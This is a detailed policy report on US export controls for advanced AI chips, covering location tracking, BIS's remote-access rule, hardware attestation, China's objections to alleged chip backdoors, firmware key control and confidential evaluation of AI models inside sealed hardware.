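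The fear of lost sales follows from the same distrust. A foreign customer who believes that the US government can watch its data centre may buy from someone else, even if the belief is exaggerated. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the sales at stake are mainly in other countries. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, asks whether such measures will preserve or erode global trust in American technology, and whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions.

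Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology have argued that the Act would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to an NBC News report in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These companies could profit from a tracking requirement, and chipmakers could profit from avoiding one. Neither side has published good evidence on how many customers the chipmakers would lose. Nvidia's new rule for foreign neoclouds may provide some evidence, because it puts customers under a similar requirement before the Act does.

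### Who would check the reports

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the Act. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), it estimates the cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or $240,000 a year for each employee. The total is less than half of one per cent of the alleged value of the Super Micro servers. Congress would have to provide the money separately, so the Act could take effect before BIS had hired anyone.

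These ten people would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate doesn't mention visits to foreign data centres or investigations of chips that fail a check. If the rules covered one million chips and 0.1% of them needed a report each month, BIS would receive 1,000 monthly reports. Each of the ten employees would have 100 to investigate, on top of the work the budget office counted.

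Accredited private auditors could relieve BIS of some of this work. The Act doesn't say who must perform an on-site audit, so Commerce could approve firms to do it and withdraw approval from any that missed an obvious fraud. But if a data centre chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors itself and repeating a random sample of their inspections.

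Employees and business partners sometimes know about violations that auditors miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward and protect whistleblowers who report export violations. Someone who saw a colleague move a label from one server to another could tell BIS, which has few investigators, where to look. The bill would help less in countries where informing a foreign government is dangerous, and BIS would still need staff to follow up on tips.

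### Foster's plan for chips that need a licence to run

If the Chip Security Act works as intended, BIS will learn that a chip has gone to Shanghai, but the chip will keep working there. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before going online.

The plan revives part of his original idea. Reuters reported in May 2025 that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act left this out. If the licence check were reliable, smugglers would have no usable chips to sell, and BIS would depend less on finding each diverted chip. The check would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, which is much harder than meeting any requirement in the Act.

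Foster's plan also lends support to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's prediction, since whoever issues the licences could shut down a processor by withholding one. Foreign buyers who accept location checks in 2027 will have reason to ask whether licences will be required next. Extending that requirement to chips they already own would be difficult, because those chips would need new firmware and an owner who had smuggled them would have no reason to install it.

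## The US remote access rule: who may use chips in foreign data centres

A chip can stay in the data centre for which BIS licensed it and pass every attestation and location check, yet be used full-time by a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 extends export controls to this kind of rental. The rule relies on licences and customer records rather than on the chips themselves.

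The chip rental trade grew after BIS tightened controls on exports to China in the early 2020s. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention computing power sold as a service, so Chinese companies could apparently still rent the best chips even though they couldn't buy them.

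On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies but gave no breakdown.

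### Which chips, tenants and amounts

The rule covers most chips in category 3A090 and the computers in 4A090 that contain them. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these goods needs a licence if they know the goods are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million points of total processing performance to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China.

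The exporter applies the threshold by adding up the scores of the chips that restricted companies can use. TechCrunch estimates that 12 million points equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 16,000 points per chip, so 375 chips with twice that score would reach the threshold.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between two buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites count together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether several restricted tenants also count together. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to computing power for "a company", while Holland & Knight write of "entities". If BIS counted each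 tenant separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of five Chinese companies without a licence. A cautious operator will add all the tenants' chips together until BIS settles the point.

A second test, in the wording that Holland & Knight quote, has no minimum size. BIS now says that its 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" also applies when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. A supplier would therefore need a licence to equip a site with only 100 H100s if a Chinese company would use 60 of them. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their computing services outside China. That would keep them within this limit but not necessarily below 12 million points, because 49% of a large data centre can be far more than 750 chips.

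Under the rule, BIS also considers who the tenant's own customers are. If a Singapore company rents chips to train AI models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, BIS treats the computing power as provided for the Chinese company. The wording that Holland & Knight quote doesn't settle whether publishing a model for anyone to download counts as supplying it.

The rule exempts one type of work, "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. Restricted companies may rent any amount of computing power for these systems if the systems have no other purpose or use and the party relying on the exemption files a report with BIS. This could matter a good deal to ByteDance, whose main product is a feed of recommended videos.

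The control applies to data centres outside the United States, according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It therefore does not appear to affect a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia.

### Licences, notices and records

The supplier must investigate before it ships. Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. It must obtain and keep records about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the supplier concludes that it needs no licence, it must still warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

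An operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to restricted companies needs a licence, even after the chips are delivered. Operators that were already doing this before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS reviews these applications case by case and offers no general exceptions. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so details may still change.

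Shipments to the five countries listed in the rule for diversion risk, including Malaysia, need a licence regardless of who the tenants are. The exemption for recipients headquartered in the US applies only if BIS receives monthly reports. These must include the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers. BIS could learn from such a report that 1,000 chips had gone to a site in Johor, but it would need other records to match a particular chip's attestation with that shipment.

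The US can penalise foreign companies. In June 2026, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without the required licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. A small Malaysian operator with no American business would be harder to fine, though BIS could cut off its supply of chips. Commerce also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions.

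### Whether existing law authorises the rule

BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this advice with the new rule, which appears to regulate the service as well as the chips. BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

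The text of the rule describes it as "a logical extension of existing controls". That defence is fairly strong for new shipments, since BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. It is weaker when an operator signs a new rental contract for chips that arrived years ago, because no goods cross a border or change hands. A court might uphold the rule for new shipments but reject it for new rentals of chips already abroad. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, and WilmerHale takes that statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

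BIS says the 2023 restriction always covered main remote users, and it advises companies that broke it to report themselves. This claim about the past is harder to defend, because in May 2025 BIS had described supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An exporter could reasonably have read this to mean that civilian rentals were lawful.

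Further guidance on 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 restriction applies to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) gives Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as examples of places where such a company would still need a licence to receive chips. Renting time on someone else's chips is different from receiving them, so cloud companies got no clear warning from this guidance either.

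Congress could remove the doubt about BIS's power over rented computing. Its leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which deals with chip sales to China, to the annual defence bill. Nobody seriously disputes BIS's power over chip exports, so the Act would strengthen the legal basis for the remote access rule only if the final text also covers rented computing.

### Earlier conditions on foreign data centres

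Commerce first tried to regulate cloud customers through their American providers. In January 2024, it proposed requiring companies that sell "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing power and storage) to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of these services was vague enough to cover virtually any online service where users enter information. A threshold based on computing power avoids most of that problem, because an ordinary web host has far fewer than 750 H100s.

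Commerce then offered foreign data centres easier access to chips in return for supervision. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let approved data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to submit a detailed cybersecurity plan, and approved sites had to send BIS periodic reports and accept on-site inspections, according to the trade publication Capacity. It quotes Andrew Lipman, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis, who called the change welcome news for operators outside the United States.

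BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, went much further and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It placed 18 favoured countries in a first tier and limited how many chips most others could receive. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models and divided approved data-centre companies into two classes. According to a US Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a "universal" validated end user could use a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5.

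To hold universal status, a company had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries. It also had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the favoured countries, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. An exception for small orders let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million points a year, according to BIS. That is more than twice the present threshold for restricted tenants, but the exception did not cover prohibited users, so the comparison only shows what BIS considered a small amount.

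The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the framework controlled mainstream products worldwide regardless of how customers used them or how many chips they connected, and it criticised the country quotas. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, then formally repealed it with the November 2026 rule. The repeal also abolished the validated data-centre programme, which offered operators easier imports in return for supervision, including inspections. BIS can still make inspections a condition of individual licences.

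Under a January 2026 rule, BIS may approve sales of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China after reviewing each application case by case. Shipments of a model to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says exporters may count either units or total performance. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires the exporter to certify that the sales won't reduce supply to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

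An independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export to verify the chips' performance and security. The test can confirm that a box contains H200s and not a more powerful model, but not who will use them a year later. The laboratory would be a convenient place to record serial numbers or the chip fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose.

Under the two rules, a Chinese company may apply to have H200s delivered to Shanghai, while a Malaysian operator needs a licence to rent that company more than about 750 of the same chips. BIS decides both kinds of application case by case. But once the chips are in Shanghai, the Chinese buyer is responsible for checking remote users, and its government may not let American inspectors verify those checks.

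### One data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company has imported 1,000 Blackwell GPUs to Johor under a BIS licence. If each GPU scores 40,000 points, a round figure for illustration, the threshold is 300 chips. A Malaysian bank rents 350 chips, a Chinese games company rents 200, a start-up in Singapore rents 250, and the operator reports the other 200 as idle. The declared restricted use is the Chinese company's 200 chips, or 8 million points. This is below the threshold, so the operator needs no further licence.

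If the start-up is secretly training a model for the same games company, that company's total rises to 450 chips, or 18 million points, and the operator needs a licence. Every chip is still in Johor and would pass the same attestation as before.

| What the operator has to show | Best evidence available now |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 chips are genuine and still responding | Attestation, matched with a list of exported serial numbers |
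| The chips are in Malaysia | Timed replies, which are approximate, or a visit |
| Who the tenants are and who owns them | Customer identity checks |
| How many chips each tenant uses | The operator's own records, partly checkable against monitoring data |
| For whom the start-up trains its models | Nothing beyond the start-up's word |
| That chips rented for recommender systems do nothing else | Nothing beyond the report to BIS |

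To identify its tenants, the operator can ask for registration papers, trace each company's shareholders and compare the names with US lists of restricted parties. These checks will catch a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary it openly owns. They work less well against a front company with local directors. The rule also covers control as well as ownership, which makes tenants harder to check because a Chinese company might control a start-up through a loan or an exclusive contract without holding any shares.

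Cadence, a large American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million after admitting that it had supplied China's National University of Defense Technology through an alias, Central South CAD Center. There were plenty of clues to the customer's identity, since the two organisations shared staff and some of the equipment was on the university's campus. A cloud operator would have fewer clues, because its tenant only logs in remotely and can disguise the connection with a virtual private network.

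Monitoring data can help verify how many chips each tenant uses. If 200 chips that the operator reports as idle run at full power for a month, the report is false. But attestation doesn't cover the monitoring data, so an operator willing to hide a tenant might also alter it.

The start-up's work is the hardest part to check. If it rents chips in confidential-computing mode, even an honest operator can't see what the start-up is training. Proofs about a workload could show which program runs inside the shielded memory, but not who will receive the finished model. The start-up can send the model to Beijing as an ordinary file long after the chips have been assigned to another job. An auditor would have to examine the start-up's contracts and bank records in Singapore, but the start-up's agreement with a data centre in Johor may not give the auditor the right to do so.

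The recommender exemption has a similar weakness. A company could use its rented chips to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. Attestation of every program on the chips might reveal the change, but the exemption, as the law firms describe it, requires only a report.

### What Malaysia and the Emirates have agreed to

In early November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare these figures with the Johor operator's inventory, and high power use might show that the supposedly idle chips were running. The figures would not identify the tenants. Malaysia has a reason to share the data with Washington, because BIS considers each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement when reviewing licences for the five countries.

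The United Arab Emirates obtained easier access through a political agreement. In May 2025, it signed a framework on AI cooperation with the United States. On 10 July 2026, BIS said it was approving the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers in the country without individual licences. In return, the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match investments with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. BIS also cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse, but its announcement describes no inspections, attestations or customer records to verify that commitment.

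The November rule added a licence requirement for chips going to the Emirates but exempted transactions that involve only approved parties. This exemption doesn't appear to cover customers who rent chips from those parties. An approved company in Abu Dhabi that rented 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company would exceed the threshold of 12 million points, and the remote access control allows no licence exceptions unless BIS specifically provides one. The Abu Dhabi company would have to make the same checks on its customers as the operator in Johor, even though it needed no licence to receive its chips.

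## China's objection to Nvidia's chips, and how a buyer could check foreign hardware

American export controls treat the foreign buyer as a potential cheat. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator turned suspicion on the seller, summoning Nvidia to explain whether outsiders could track its H20 chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker Hopper-generation chip, for the Chinese market, and CSIS notes that the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on its sale weeks earlier.

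### The H20 dispute

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, asked Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting material. Its statement, as quoted by TRT World, said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the risks only as alleged.

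The claim about lawmakers was true, but it referred to the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed and which could not have changed chips already on sale. The claim about mature technology was about the chips themselves, but the regulator did not name the experts or describe any test.

Later evidence partly supports the regulator's concern about tracking. According to TRT World, the optional location software that Nvidia described in December 2025 relies on communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, pointed Transformer to Nvidia documentation showing that the company's processors already contain the key needed for a location check. The hardware could therefore support a location check, but only after someone installed software to run it. Neither source describes a way to shut the chips down remotely.

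Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", in a statement to the Associated Press that Fortune (2025) carried. Nvidia's later and longer post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The post also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence.

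Nvidia distinguishes such hardware from optional software that the user controls, like a phone's remote-wipe function. That distinction is harder to apply to foreign neoclouds now that Nvidia requires them to install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia also praises independent validation in the post but doesn't explain how a foreign buyer could carry it out. Even if Nvidia's denial is true, it covers only the chips and firmware that existed when the company wrote it.

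### Chinese purchases since the summons

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. American officials then approved about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Few arrived at first, and the head of BIS told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

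Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report in The Information that Beijing's total approvals might stay below 200,000. That would be less than a quarter of the number Washington had approved. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

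Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. CNA's sources said about 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

China's wish to depend less on American technology explains these limits better than a fear of backdoors does. A regulator convinced that Nvidia's chips were unsafe would have little reason to allow them for training but discourage them for other work. Chinese companies appear even less worried. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, and that the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled in a year. The two motives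 overlap, because a country that depends heavily on foreign chips has more to lose if someone can disable them.

China's foreign ministry has also objected to American controls that apply abroad. It described BIS's November rule on remote access as economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On 1 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged to two House committees that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China. Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’* reports that the ministry said two days later it was unaware of the details. JawaPos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* reports that the ministry's spokesman opposed turning trade and technology into security issues after Huang repeated the admission to a Senate committee on 3 December. However,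 China's regulator had treated Nvidia's H20 chip as a security issue sixteen months earlier.

### Who controls the signing keys

Nvidia holds the key that signs its GPUs' firmware, so it decides which versions secure boot accepts as genuine. The US government has legal power over Nvidia that Malaysia and China lack. BIS sees a daily signed report from a GPU in Johor as an audit of an exported product, but a Malaysian official may, just as accurately, see it as a foreign company monitoring equipment in Malaysia whose firmware only that company can change.

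China's complaint covered both tracking and remote shutdown, which require different capabilities. A chip's reply to a landmark server shows which chip responded, when, and how far from the server it could be at most. The reply normally also reveals the network address it came from, and if the chip adds an attestation, that shows which firmware is running. The server receives no customer data or model weights, and timing a reply does not let it change the chip.

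These replies would still be sensitive if a foreign government collected them from a whole country, because it could count the working chips and notice when a new data centre opened. A buyer might therefore accept location checks but insist on limits on who sees the results and how long they keep them.

A signed firmware update could slow the chip down, stop it from starting after a certain date, weaken its encryption or make it send location reports. Secure boot would accept the update, and attestation would correctly report it as genuine.

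An operator can usually decline to install a firmware update, so updates don't automatically give the manufacturer remote control of a chip. But an operator who refuses every update misses security fixes, and newer drivers may eventually stop working with old firmware. A buyer therefore needs to know whether anyone besides the manufacturer can examine an update and reject it without losing the use of the chip.

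### Open designs and firmware review

Publishing the design of the root of trust can reduce the buyer's dependence on the manufacturer's word. OpenTitan, maintained by the nonprofit lowRISC, is an open-source design for a root of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, is an open design meant to be built into larger chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security processors for AI chips, cites a published security verification of OpenTitan.

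If the root of trust has an open design, a buyer's engineers can study how the chip creates and protects its keys. They can look for an undocumented command or a second signing key that the start-up code would accept, and test the design in simulation before anyone manufactures it. But they cannot tell from the published files whether the chip in their server matches the design. The root of trust is a very small part of a GPU, and the manufacturer may keep the rest secret. Publishing the design also does not change who holds the signing key.

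Independent firmware review covers the software that runs on the chip. A laboratory reads the source code and compiles it. If the result has the same hash as the manufacturer's file, the laboratory knows the release was built from the code it read. Attestation can then show which chips are running that release. Without a reproducible build, the manufacturer could show reviewers harmless source code and ship firmware built from different code.

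A review could expose a shutdown command, an unexplained network message or weak encryption. It is less likely to catch a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and it doesn't cover functions built into the circuits. The laboratory also has to repeat the work for each update, sometimes within days if the update fixes a serious vulnerability. The manufacturer has to reveal trade secrets to a foreign laboratory, which may find flaws and share them only with its own government.

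### A verifier run by the buyer's country

Malaysia, for example, could run its own verifier and accept only firmware hashes that its reviewers had approved. If Nvidia signed a new version that secretly reported the chip's location, the verifier would reject the chip because the new hash had not been approved, even though Nvidia's signature was valid. This check would be most useful against a version that the manufacturer signed for only one customer, because its hash would differ from that of the firmware other countries had reviewed.

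The exporting country could check the same kind of signed report with its own verifier. BIS and a Malaysian agency would each challenge the chip and check its report against their own list of approved hashes. Neither would have to trust the other's computers, although both would rely on Nvidia's certificates to show that the chip was genuine. They would still need to agree on what happens when one accepts a chip and the other rejects it.

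A national verifier cannot detect a harmful function in firmware that its reviewers mistakenly approved, or altered hardware that reports an approved hash while running different code. The data centre would still have to keep work off any chip the verifier rejects, which would be expensive if the same update has reached thousands of GPUs.

### Splitting the signing key

Several parties can share control over new firmware, so that no single company or government can approve a version alone. The chip's fixed code might hold several public keys and require a minimum number of valid signatures. Alternatively, the parties can each hold a share of one private key and produce a signature only when enough of them take part. If *n* parties hold keys and the chip requires *k* approvals, then

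parties needed to approve an update = *k*

parties needed to block an update = *n* − *k* + 1

Suppose Nvidia, an American auditor and a Malaysian auditor each hold a key. If the chip requires two approvals, Nvidia and the American auditor can outvote the Malaysian one, so the arrangement doesn't protect Malaysia from pressure by Washington. If the chip requires all three, Malaysia can block a shutdown function, but also an urgent security fix or a location check that BIS has made a condition of sale. Caliptra's design includes a simpler form of sharing that lets the chip's owner add a second signature to the root of trust's firmware.

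Split keys prevent any one party from secretly issuing an update. They don't reveal what an update contains, so a key holder without competent reviewers will tend to sign whatever it receives. They also don't protect against a hidden function already in the chip. The manufacturer has to build in the split-key rule before sale, because an owner normally can't replace the chip's fixed code.

### Checking how the chip was made

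All the methods above assume that the factory made the chip according to its design. Ordinary tests mostly check that a chip does what its designers intended, and may not reveal that it also does something else. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* divides the problem into four parts: a design that inspectors can check, a trustworthy blueprint, a physical examination of the chip, and a reason for users to trust the examiner.

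The most direct way to check chips is to cut them open and compare their circuits with the original layout. *Design for Assurance* (2023), a paper on hidden malicious circuits, calls this potentially effective when the layout is available. Cutting destroys the chips, so inspectors can only test a sample. If someone had altered a fifth of the chips in a large shipment, a random sample of ten would have about an 89% chance of including at least one altered chip. At the unofficial Chinese price that CNA reports, ten H200s would cost more than $1.1 million.

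Checking a sample of chips is a good way to catch a backdoor added to a whole production run, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, but it can easily miss a few altered chips meant for one customer. Comparing a chip with its blueprint also fails if the hidden circuit is in the layout itself, because the two will match. Reviewers then have to find the circuit by understanding the design.

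Cheaper tests leave the chip intact. Inspectors can feed it many inputs to try to activate a hidden circuit, or compare measurements such as its power use with those of a sound chip. If the circuit responds only to one particular 64-bit number, trying every possible number at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Power measurements don't require the right number, but *Design for Assurance* warns that normal manufacturing differences between chips make small additions hard to detect.

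The testers who check the chips may also be working with a saboteur, in which case they can pass chips that have been altered. Most chip designers rely on outside factories, often abroad, and *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, grades the threat when parties in the supply chain collude to insert a malicious circuit. Chips could also be altered on their way to the buyer. The American laboratory that tests H200s bound for China reassures US officials, but a suspicious Chinese buyer may see it as another place where someone could tamper with the chips, and would want to take samples after delivery.

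*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), examined threats from design through manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. The weaknesses described above support that conclusion, because a laboratory that dissects a chip cannot check firmware the operator installs later, and a firmware reviewer cannot see an altered circuit.

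In their survey, Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips and production steps where an attack would do the most harm. A government might dissect samples of the chips it buys for a military data centre and rely on firmware review for those in a university. They also propose neutral third-party authorities and ways of sharing factory data without exposing trade secrets, and they think these could work even between geopolitical rivals. The neutral authority may be the hardest part to arrange, because Nvidia and its manufacturers would have to give it detailed designs and access to production, and Beijing and Washington would each have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it.

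### Whether tracking loses sales or allows more of them

Opponents of tracking argue that it will drive buyers to other suppliers. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet partly because they worried that the US could control it through its software. It also says that European and Asian companies advertised their products as alternatives to the Clipper Chip. Transformer adds that foreign governments might turn to Huawei if they came to distrust tracked American chips.

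These comparisons are only suggestive. CSIS lists rising costs among the reasons for the F-35 decisions, and the Clipper Chip gave a government access to private messages, which a chip's reply to a location check does not. A buyer who rejects Nvidia's chips also needs an adequate alternative, and Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. China's turn to domestic chips is weak evidence about tracking, because Beijing had already used export controls to justify investing in its own chipmakers.

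The opposite argument is that proof of compliance would let exporting countries approve more sales. CSIS itself recommends voluntary verification, with companies that take part getting simpler access to American technology. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* compares AI models to used cars, which buyers were reluctant to purchase until the odometer let sellers prove how far a car had travelled. Similarly, BIS might approve an order it would otherwise refuse if a Malaysian data centre could prove where its chips were.

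The H200 sales show that Washington can also approve large exports for other reasons. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists no location check among the conditions on those sales. Alibaba and ByteDance tried to influence the conditions through Nvidia, which collected their edits and passed on their views to US officials, according to a congressional summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. At least some large customers would evidently rather negotiate the terms than give up the chips, though it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the changes.

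Buyers outside China have more to gain from such a bargain, because Beijing's import limits don't apply to them. But they have reason to doubt it will last, because in November 2026 BIS abolished its validated data-centre programme, an earlier bargain of the same kind.

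## Testing an AI model inside sealed hardware

A buyer who has checked a chip's circuits and firmware still doesn't know how an AI model running on it will behave. Someone has to test the model, and when the developer and the auditor are in different countries, the test can expose valuable secrets, such as the developer's weights and the auditor's questions. Researchers have begun to run such tests inside trusted execution environments, where the weights and questions stay secret and both sides should be able to trust the result.

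### Why neither side wants to go first

Suppose a government institute in Singapore wants to test an American company's model. The company could send the weights to Singapore, but if anyone copied them there, the company could never get them back. The institute could instead send its questions to the model over the internet, but then the company could record them. A developer that has the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score will show little about how it handles new questions. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this benchmark contamination. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such tests, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that one side had to take one of these risks in every outside evaluation before 2026.

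Both sides may also distrust the result. The institute can't see which model answered its questions, so the company could substitute a more cautious one. If the test runs in Singapore, the company can't see how the institute scored the answers.

In principle, cryptography alone could protect both secrets. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so neither side would have to trust a chipmaker to keep its secret. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that homomorphic encryption can make operations up to 10,000 times slower, which is too slow for large language models. Sealed hardware is far faster, but both sides must trust its manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

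### The protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full protocol for a sealed test. The steps below follow it, except that both sides read the audit code, as in a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute.

1. The developer and the auditor read the audit code, which is the program that puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. They also agree on the software that the sealed machine will start with. Each side computes the hashes for itself.
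2. The trusted execution environment starts from the agreed software and generates a new pair of encryption keys. It sends out the public key in an attestation that also contains the hash of the software.
3. Each side checks the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions, so that only the sealed machine can decrypt them.
4. The machine decrypts and hashes both files, then runs the audit code in a sandbox, an isolated area from which the code can't tamper with the earlier measurements.
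5. The code produces a single result *R*. The machine signs a statement that ties this result to everything that went into it, and publishes the statement in a public log:

statement = sign(hash(model), hash(audit code), hash(questions), *R*)

Encryption protects the files on their way in, but a dishonest auditor could still write audit code that copies part of the model into the result. If the only output is a score out of 500, it can carry at most about nine bits of information, while even a compressed model with 8 billion parameters contains about 32 billion bits. Code that returns the model's full written answers could leak much more. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that a secure enclave (another name for a trusted execution environment) keeps two parties' secrets from each other only if someone builds a suitable procedure on top of it.

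In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, only the auditor and a regulator see the audit code, which hides the auditor's methods as well as its questions from the developer. The developer relies on the sandbox and the single result to protect its weights. A developer with a very valuable model would have good reason to insist on reading the code.

A developer could also cheat by repeating the test and publishing only its best score. When Schnabl and colleagues ran the same small model three times on different computer set-ups, its score on a general-knowledge test ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%, because the model chooses its words partly at random. But each sealed machine generates new keys, so the auditor must encrypt and send the questions again for every run and will know how many runs there were.

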